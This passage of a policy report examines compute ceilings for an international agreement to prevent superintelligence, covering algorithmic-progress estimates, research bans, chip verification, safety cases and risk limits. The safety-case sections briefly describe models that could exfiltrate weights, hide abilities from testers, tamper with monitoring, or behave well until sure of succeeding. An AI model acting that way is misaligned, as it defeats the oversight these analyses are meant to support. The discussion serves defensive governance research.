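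MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of a public capability index. Across levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. But results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which one reader took as proof that the method was unreliable. The same reader suspected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had inflated the result, because almost any successor would look efficient beside them. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The reader then made a forecast for the following year that implied a fall of about thirteenfold, which is close to the paper's median.

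Experiments on small models give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with individual inventions removed and found that most inventions saved less than half the compute. The transformer was the exception, and its advantage over an older design called the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold in their smaller comparison to 29-fold in a larger one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data made up 88 percent of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the models they trained had at most 29 million weights.

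In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's best-known open recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. They expect larger models to benefit less from careful filtering, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or machine-written data.

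| Source | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Small pretraining experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Four estimates pooled, mainly of the cost of running models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× | Loss |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2–37× | Length of tasks that models can finish |
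| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Combined test scores |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Ho's best guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | Its author's best guess for catching up |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives its rate from METR's records of the length of tasks AI models can complete. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, so that figure mostly reflects more efficient inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

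Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat another developer's achievement falls. Followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. A ceiling intended to stop people from making more models like today's best would have to keep up with that rate, especially if the old models stay available as teachers. Whether a ceiling intended only to prevent superintelligence works depends on how fast methods improve at things no model has done yet. That rate is probably slower, but nobody can measure it directly.

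### What a fixed ceiling allows after four years

If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, developers need 3^4 = 81 times less after four years. To hold capability constant, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22. The table repeats this calculation for other rates. It also shows how long 16 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take to reach the lowered ceiling. For a ceiling that stays at 10^24, it shows how long it would take before a run of that size could match one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's.

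| Yearly improvement | Ceiling needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s | Until 10^24 matches 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4 months | 14 years |
| 2.1× | 5.1 × 10^22 | 5 weeks | 8.4 years |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 5.7 years |
| 6× | 7.7 × 10^20 | 13 hours | 3.5 years |
| 10× | 10^20 | 1.7 hours | 2.7 years |
| 20× | 6 × 10^18 | 7 minutes | 2.1 years |

Inspectors would also have to look for smaller groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later, a drop of roughly 3-fold a year. Chips also get about 1.3-fold cheaper each year for the same performance. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $4,300 in four years.

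A limit on compute might slow this progress by itself. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the biggest gains appear only in large runs, a limit makes them harder to discover and use. Researchers at AI companies have a similar experience. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." People restricted to small runs would waste time on ideas like these and overlook some that work only in large runs.

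This is a point in favour of a ceiling, but the effect may be small at 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so developers training legally under MIRI's limit could still get all the large gains it describes. They would miss only the inventions that start to help above 10^24 FLOP. Data would also keep improving, and better data seems to matter at every scale tested.

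### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. MIRI's draft lets governments change the thresholds, but either the United States or China could veto a reduction. Drafters could instead make the limit fall every year unless both countries agree to stop it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It set dates for cutting the production of gases that damage the ozone layer, and its members could tighten those cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone.

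However, a kilogram of those gases does about the same damage every year, while negotiators setting a schedule for compute have to predict how quickly research will improve training methods. Suppose they assume that methods improve 2.1-fold a year and the true rate is tenfold. After four years the ceiling would be 5.1 × 10^22, and a developer training at that limit could match a run of about 5 × 10^26 with the original methods. If they assume tenfold and the true rate is 2.1-fold, the ceiling would be about 500 times lower than it needed to be, making a great deal of harmless work illegal. Both rates are in the table of published estimates.

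Inspectors could correct the schedule by measuring progress. Each year they might train a set of small models with the best public methods and measure how much compute those methods saved, much as Patel and Han did. These tests would miss gains that appear only in larger runs and any methods that a government laboratory had kept secret. A schedule also can't account for a sudden jump in progress. Another invention like the transformer would offset two years of planned reductions at once, and perhaps nobody would notice until someone had trained a model with it.

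Even a correct schedule would eventually restrict ordinary computers. At threefold a year, the ceiling would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's inspectors start checking training runs, after about four years and two months. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. After four years, a limit of 16 H100s would be down to 16/81, or about a fifth, of one H100, which is roughly the computing power of a good home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it would be wrong to try. A schedule can therefore keep the limit useful for longer, perhaps by several years, but it can't support an agreement that has to last for decades.

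### Allowing only approved methods

MIRI would also freeze training methods. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use techniques that existed before the agreement, and MIRI expects inspectors to keep a list of them. Inspectors would treat any newer technique they found in a developer's code as evidence of forbidden research. The big advantage over a schedule is that nobody has to predict the rate of progress. As long as the list works, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP should produce about as capable a model in year ten as in year one.

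The list would have to cover data as well as code. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gains that Patel and Han attribute to data and recipes came from data. Inspectors could approve particular collections of text, but people would reasonably want models that know about events after the start date. Someone would then have to decide whether a newly filtered collection only updated the data or also improved it.

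Developers may also find new gains in old methods. Gundlach and colleagues mention a simple training technique that researchers long thought was inferior to its rival for transformers, until a study found settings that nearly closed the gap. A developer could make the same kind of discovery using only approved techniques. Inspectors could restrict the settings too, but good settings vary with model size, so developers need some freedom to adjust them.

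Compiling the list would be awkward because the leading companies keep their best methods secret, and an American company would have to show them to Chinese inspectors to prove that they were old enough to be legal. A company that refused would lose the right to use them. Governments might accept this for a few companies, since the alternative is to shut down those companies' training altogether.

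The approved list wouldn't apply to runs below 10^22, which inspectors don't see. If secret research kept making training three times as efficient each year, a hidden run of that size could match the results of a run at the original 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years.

### Restricting the research

This is why MIRI thinks governments must also ban some research. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through better methods as well as more computation, so a treaty that limits only computation would still let AI improve through better methods. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see three dangers in letting it continue.

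- Ordinary progress would keep shrinking the number of chips that inspectors have to watch, until it reached consumer hardware.
- A sudden advance could undermine the agreement with little warning, whereas steady progress would at least give governments time to respond.
- Researchers might succeed with an approach other than deep learning, the present way of training large networks, and it might need far less computation.

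The ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or that would help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research towards superintelligence. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and countries have experience with similar rules for chemical weapons.

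Such a ban could be useful even if many people broke it. If it slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.3-fold, improvements that now take four years would take almost 17. Most researchers want to publish and have careers, and a method that its inventors can't discuss, test at scale or hire people to work on will improve slowly. The ceiling and the research ban would also strengthen each other, because a reliable test of a new method often takes a large run.

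Banning research into cheaper training could do considerable harm to science. This research lets universities study models they couldn't otherwise afford, and it reduces the electricity that data centres use. A biologist who wants a better protein model uses many of the same techniques as a company building a general one. The ban might also restrict safety research, since understanding how a model learns is a good way to find out how to make it learn faster. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the ban narrow and exempt specific applications, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI.

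Defining the forbidden research may be an even bigger problem. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was mainly about machine translation. An official reviewing it under MIRI's rules would probably have seen a narrow, beneficial application, the kind the rules are supposed to protect. The official could not have known that the same design would advance general models by years.

The draft's first article forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Two rival governments would therefore have to agree on whether a piece of research brings closer a system that nobody has built, which is the problem the compute limit was supposed to avoid. Drafters could instead list the forbidden topics, such as new network designs, training techniques and ways of selecting data for general models. Researchers would then know fairly well what they may do. But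 a fixed list would miss any approach that nobody had thought of, the third of MIRI's dangers. A body with the power to add topics would have to make the same contested judgements.

A compute limit on experiments wouldn't be enough either. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which inspectors would start checking under MIRI's proposal. One H100 can complete a run of that size in about three hours. A patient group would learn little from one such run, but it could carry out hundreds without coming near a threshold.

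A research ban could still be useful despite these problems. Courts and export officials work with imperfect definitions, and a ban that covered only the obvious cases, such as companies openly working on the next general model, would stop most of the people who now do the work. But it would be a poor basis for accusing another country of cheating, so those accusations would still have to be based mostly on the compute limit.

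### Whether a cap helps the followers

Some critics think a fixed cap would make matters worse by holding back the few companies that can afford enormous runs while better methods bring dangerous capabilities within reach of everyone else. A run at the 10^24 limit costs about a million dollars, which thousands of organisations could afford. Governments might have to watch hundreds of small groups, any of which could find the decisive improvement, instead of a handful of large companies with safety teams. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that large developers have gained the most from new methods gives this view some support, because a cap would remove that advantage.

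The criticism is strong against a fixed cap that leaves research unrestricted, but weaker against the combination MIRI proposes. Followers also catch up without a cap, often within a year, and at a much higher level of capability. A cap reduces the leaders' head start, but it also delays when anyone reaches the most dangerous levels.

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on whether the leading companies are safer than the rest. For biological weapons they almost certainly are, because they can refuse requests and monitor their customers, and having more capable developers makes it more likely that one will be careless or malicious. For loss of control it is less clear. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, when it is built matters much more than who builds it, and a delay is valuable even if it leads to more developers competing.

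### When the researchers are AI systems

Interviews and whistleblowers work on people, but MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, and AI companies already report that their models speed up research. Tadepalli studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or additional human staff. The share of research tasks done by models and the amount of that work each chip can do would both have to grow quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which efficiency improves.

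If such an acceleration began, a schedule based on past rates would quickly fall behind, and a state could do forbidden research with a few trusted employees and many AI agents. MIRI concedes that research restrictions would become harder to verify if models that can do AI research spread widely. Inspectors would then need to know what the permitted models were being used for, as well as how much computation had gone into training new ones.

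## Checking that no large run is taking place

Rival states are unlikely to keep a limit on AI training unless each can check that the other is keeping it too. Researchers call this verification, and the need for it is a main reason for limiting compute instead of something closer to the danger. AI chips are specialised, expensive objects that sit in buildings and use a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares tracking compute with tracking electricity, data or algorithms, and concludes that inspectors could account for compute with less intrusion. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up far less space than chips.

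Scher and Thiergart divide the job into three steps. Inspectors locate the chips, set aside hardware that couldn't support a large run, and confirm what the rest is doing. They want checks that would make a violation far harder even for a government willing to spend billions on breaking the agreement, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times longer. At 100 times longer, a two-week run would take almost four years.

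### Finding the chips

Governments could start by making owners register their chips and the chips' locations. Inspectors would then visit the sites, look for a random sample of the registered chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under a year. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. For 13 years, it let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh the vehicles coming out.

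MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets fairly strict rules. Governments would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

New chips are the easier part because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. The draft would halt AI chip production at any factory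 inspectors couldn't monitor.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are presumably doing ordinary work for small firms, but nobody can currently show that. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only about 15 percent of the total.

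Timing a chip's replies could also help to locate it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect this key well enough against a government with physical access to the chip, and they allow two to four years for a better version.

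American export controls may provide some practice sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on chips' locations, users and uses that officials, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce in about a year. It suggests the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But a treaty with a low ceiling may fail if a few thousand chips go missing, whereas an export rule can still do some good.

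### Setting aside hardware that doesn't matter

Watching every computer would be intolerable, so inspectors would ignore most of them. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which excludes most gaming cards and ordinary processors. Inspectors might also ignore sites with only a few AI chips.

Checking is difficult because developers can train one model at several sites, as Google did with its early Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 chips, divided among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government that wanted the model could afford it. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which isn't much for an industrial building. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that inspectors could safely ignore sites with hundreds or even a few thousand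 chips.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to show that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. Violations are hard to recognise directly because training and ordinary use involve the same basic arithmetic. In compute accounting, the operator of a data centre instead shows what its chips were doing for most of the time, leaving too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run.

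Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and reports every 90 days. It has 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours available in each reporting period. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 27.8 million of those chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 takes about 278,000.

| Activity and how inspectors confirm it | Chip-hours (millions) | Still unexplained (millions) |
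|---|---|---|
| Switched off, according to power meters | 3.2 | 40.0 |
| Running finished models in small groups of chips with slow outside connections | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Permitted training, after inspectors repeat a sample of it | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weather forecasting, after inspectors read the code | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The 4 million unexplained chip-hours are enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the data centre passes under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. But seven data centres with the same gap could together reach the limit in one period, or this one could reach it alone over seven periods. Inspectors therefore have to add up unexplained hours across sites and over time.

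Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the same data centre's unexplained chip time would be enough for 14 forbidden runs. To rule out even one, the operator would have to account for more than 99.3 percent of its chips' time.

That leaves very little room for measurement error. Because chips often repeat calculations, a run that a developer declares as 10^25 FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors in the example could estimate the chip time needed for the permitted training only to within 10 percent, another 800,000 chip-hours would be in doubt. That is enough for 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is small compared with the higher limit but almost three times the lower one.

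For a similar reason, Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Many of their methods rely on samples and estimates, which may not distinguish a small violation from noise. Two thousand H100s running for two months can do about 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling.

### Confirming what the chips did

Inspectors can check declared training by repeating some of it. A developer regularly saves copies of a model's weights during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose a random interval between two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first copy and see whether they arrive at the second. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 randomly chosen intervals, or 6 percent of the work, have a better than 95 percent chance of catching at least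 one lie. If the developer lied about just five intervals, the chance falls to about 27 percent.

This requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the model. No such place exists, and it might need new hardware.

Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips requires much less trust. When a developer trains a model on many groups of chips, each group works on different data, and the groups keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. A connection of 10 megabits per second would take about 44 hours to carry it, and a large run needs thousands of exchanges. The same connection can carry around 200,000 words per second, so people could still use a finished chatbot on those chips. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

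Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of about 128 chips, and consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. The limits would hinder some permitted work with images and video, which need faster connections than text. Researchers are finding ways to train across sites with less communication, which could make the limits ineffective.

The size of the groups matters too. At the speed in the example, a group of 128 chips would need almost 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about 90 days to reach 10^24. Slow connections between groups are therefore good evidence that a data centre isn't taking part in a 10^26 run, but under MIRI's ceiling inspectors would also have to find out what each group was doing, including the 24 million chip-hours in the second row of the table.

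Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power use. Power readings can reveal a large cluster, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that on their own they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors briefly read the code while the chips did permitted work, and record how much power the chips used. The inspectors would compare later readings with that record and would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

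Engineers could also attach security hardware to each AI chip. In one design, a small second processor sits beside the chip in a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the case. The processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each government would have to be sure the other hadn't built in a hidden weakness. Building equally secure functions into the AI chips themselves would take longer, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on it.

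*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to compare the record with the work that the operator declared.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

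| Method | Time to put in place | Feasibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Under 1 year | High | Getting access to the sites |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | High | Protecting each chip's secret key |
| Compute accounting | Under 1 year | Medium | Knowing how much computing the declared work needed |
| Repeating a sample of the work | 1–5 years | Medium | Building a data centre both sides trust |
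| Limits on data flow | Under 1 year | High | Better methods of training across sites |
| Comparing power use with known work | Under 2 years | High | Letting inspectors see the code at times |
| Security hardware beside the chip | 2–5 years | Medium | Trusting the hardware |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, which also assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. Baker and colleagues were hopeful a year later, but they said companies or governments had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. They expect that it will remain possible to evade the technical methods until that work is much further along.

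In the meantime, instead of relying on technology, governments could send inspectors to live on site, read code and question employees. The draft agreement would make operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from such inspectors to taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controllers noticing. That seems fair for a large run at a declared data centre, but inspectors might not know where undeclared data centres are.

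### How the height of the limit changes the job

A high limit mostly affects buildings that are hard to hide. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach MIRI's ceiling and a limit of 10^26, again assuming 10^15 operations per chip per second. The descriptions of the larger sites draw on Koopmanschap and Barten's study.

| H100-equivalents | What the site looks like | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
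|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Uses as much power as a small city | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Has unusually large cooling equipment for its size | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Two ordinary AI servers | 2 years | 200 years |

Under a 10^26 limit, inspectors can largely ignore an isolated site with 1,000 chips, but not several such sites working together. Under a 10^24 limit, that one site could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks. Scher and Thiergart aim for a 100-fold slowdown, which would then mean leaving a government that might have used 1,000 chips with no more than ten.

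Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, think the search may become quite difficult below 100, and say that finding sites at their own threshold of 16 is "likely to be challenging". Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic and conclude that finding hidden sites becomes infeasible as the sites get smaller. In one test they cite, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. That is a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

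A high limit isn't completely safe either. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government trying to conceal its chips could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

This is why Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on following chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. If the register were complete, the size of a hidden site wouldn't matter, because nobody would have chips to put in it. A low ceiling therefore depends heavily on finding the chips that companies sold before the agreement began.

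People may be the best source of information about secret sites. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are three of the six kinds of verification Baker and colleagues recommend, and governments could begin them with little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret site with 10,000 chips needs builders, technicians and suppliers, while a handful of people could run one with 16 chips.

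Inspectors might also catch a hidden project when it expands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a group with a small secret cluster would still want to use the large monitored ones, because training takes so much computing power. Inspectors checking the group's code against the list of approved methods might notice the forbidden research. This would not catch a group that could finish its project on the secret cluster.

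The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise start with a limit that can be checked, near 10^26, and lower it as the register improved. Scher and colleagues discuss a quicker version, in which governments would declare their largest data centres within 10 days and those with over 10,000 chips within the following 30. They note that any delay gives states more time to hide smaller data centres. A high starting limit would also permit models that MIRI considers too dangerous to build, so this approach makes more sense for someone who thinks the danger lies well above today's largest runs.

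### Checking a capability or perplexity limit instead

To enforce a limit on what models can do, inspectors would have to test them. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements. The inspectors must know they are testing the right model, the developer must be able to protect its weights while the inspectors protect their test questions, and the tests must show what the model can really do.

Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing that could help with the first two. It creates a locked area that runs only a program both sides have approved, and the program might release only a pass or a fail. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart consider the method nearly solved in theory for simple tests, though present chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack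 by a government. Better hardware also would not help if the test itself fails to reveal a dangerous ability.

A perplexity limit would be easier to check than a capability limit. The approved program would only run the model on a secret text and calculate one number, so inspectors wouldn't need to find the instructions and tools that make a model perform at its best. They would still need access to the weights, and the developer could have manipulated the result.

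Inspectors can sometimes check compliance with a compute limit without examining the model. If a data centre has no power, or its chips can't exchange data fast enough, it isn't taking part in a large run, whatever code its owner has written.

Governments that tested models would also still have to track chips, because a state could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one at a secret site. To rule that out, inspectors would have to do what they would do under a compute limit, which is find the chips and account for how they had been used. They could then use the repeated samples of training to confirm that the model they were testing came from the developer's declared run.

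## Replacing the proxy with a direct standard, and lifting the ban

Most supporters of a compute ceiling see it as a stopgap until regulators can judge danger directly. The replacements they mention most are safety cases, in which a developer must show that a particular system is safe, and risk limits, which cap the chance of catastrophe from a company's work, as estimated by outside assessors.

Biologists have made a change like this before. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, researchers resumed most of the work under safeguards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules that set a level of containment for each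 kind of experiment. Government researchers then tested one of the worst fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were very poor at infecting mice with the virus, and the institutes relaxed most of the rules over the next few years.

Better rules could replace a compute ceiling in the same order, but the evidence will be harder to get. AI researchers have no safe way to test a superintelligence, whereas the biologists could expose mice to the bacteria in a sealed room.

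### Safety cases

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator explains in writing why its platform is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument and can reject it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the drafters of the 2023 treaty want to require the same of AI developers, who would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

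A safety case consists of a claim about one system in one setting, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose a company wants to use a new model to write code on its own servers for six months, and claims that the model won't copy its weights to an outside computer. The argument might have three steps:

- The weights could only leave through one gateway. Engineers tested the network and found no other route.
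- A monitor at the gateway would stop an attempt. Testers staged 300 attempts, and the monitor stopped all of them.
- The staged attempts were at least as good as the model's own would be. The testers used a copy of the model that they had trained to try its hardest.

The 300 tests are good evidence, because a monitor that missed 1 percent of attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of stopping 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the result means little if the third step is wrong, for example because the model hid some of its ability from the testers, so a good reviewer would spend most of their time on that step. The company would also need a new safety case if it gave the model internet access, because the first step would no longer be true.

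Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an influential guide to such arguments in 2024. They propose that a developer list the outcomes it must prevent, divide the whole system (the models, the safeguards and the people using them) into parts, assess each part, and then assess how failures might combine. They sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | What science would have to provide |
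|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests that bring out a model's full ability, even if it hides some |
| Control | The safeguards would stop it | Testers who can attack as cleverly as the model |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | A way to tell a trustworthy model from one that is pretending |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | Good grounds for trusting the advisers |

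Developers will have to move down the table as models improve. Inability is the easiest argument to check, but it stops being true once a model is capable enough. Control fails when the model can outwit the people and programs guarding it. A safety case for superintelligence would therefore have to show that the system is trustworthy, the part of the science researchers understand least. Current tests aren't enough even for weaker systems. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations cannot act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

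Companies already use something similar for their own decisions. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has called for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The framework also covers large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a published report that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning. Anthropic committed in February 2026 to publishing wider risk reports every few months. The AI Security Institute has helped write sample safety cases, including one for a coding agent much like the example above.

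In all of these arrangements, the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the American government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. A treaty would also need foreign examiners, who would have to see the evidence behind the argument.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. A fire brought down a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a product to launch has a stronger reason to assume that its system is safe.

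### A limit on assessed risk

The last of the four options in the AI Futures Project's plan for pacing AI is to limit risk itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month, with a group of outside assessors enforcing the limit. They consider this the ideal system if governments can run it well.

The main attraction of a risk limit is that it rewards companies for anything that makes their work safer. A company might switch to a training method that is safer but needs ten times as much compute. That switch could make its project illegal under a compute ceiling, but would leave it further below a risk limit. Companies would also have a reason to agree with each other to use the safer method. A company with a strong safety case could build a more capable model, which could help with safety research.

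A company that stayed exactly at the 1 percent limit would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and three such companies together would have a 30 percent chance.

Checking whether the assessors were right would also be very hard. A company whose true risk was 1 percent a month would get through a year without a catastrophe 89 percent of the time. At 5 percent a month, it would still do so 54 percent of the time. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for either figure, and nobody could learn much if a catastrophe did happen.

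Assessors would need to learn from events more common than catastrophes. Aviation regulators study near misses and failures of single parts, and AI assessors could similarly study incidents in which models break out of test environments or tamper with monitoring. They could predict how often such incidents will happen, and governments could stop using assessors who predict badly. Researchers would still have to work out how the number of small incidents relates to the chance of a large one. There may be no such relationship for a model that behaves perfectly until it is sure of succeeding.

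Until then, much of each estimate would be opinion. Suppose three competent assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.8 and 10 percent. The company would pass if judged by the median, 0.8 percent, but fail if judged by the average, 3.6 percent. If companies could choose their own assessors, they would choose the one with the lowest estimate, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for a good credit rating. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private assessors should need government approval, and that the government must keep the power to act itself.

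But governments can misuse that power. Lifland and colleagues warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the option they prefer more vulnerable than the others to malice and incompetence. Something close to this may have happened in June 2026. ARI describes how the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. According to War on the Rocks, the order against Anthropic came within a day of a report that Amazon's security researchers had found a way around the safeguards on two of its models. Even Anthropic's own employees lost access. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. In March, after Anthropic asked for restrictions on the use of its models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk.

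The government may have had good reasons, but without published evidence or an agreed standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked. The same suspicion would arise between rival states whenever an assessor from one failed a project in the other.

### Letting compute select and auditors decide

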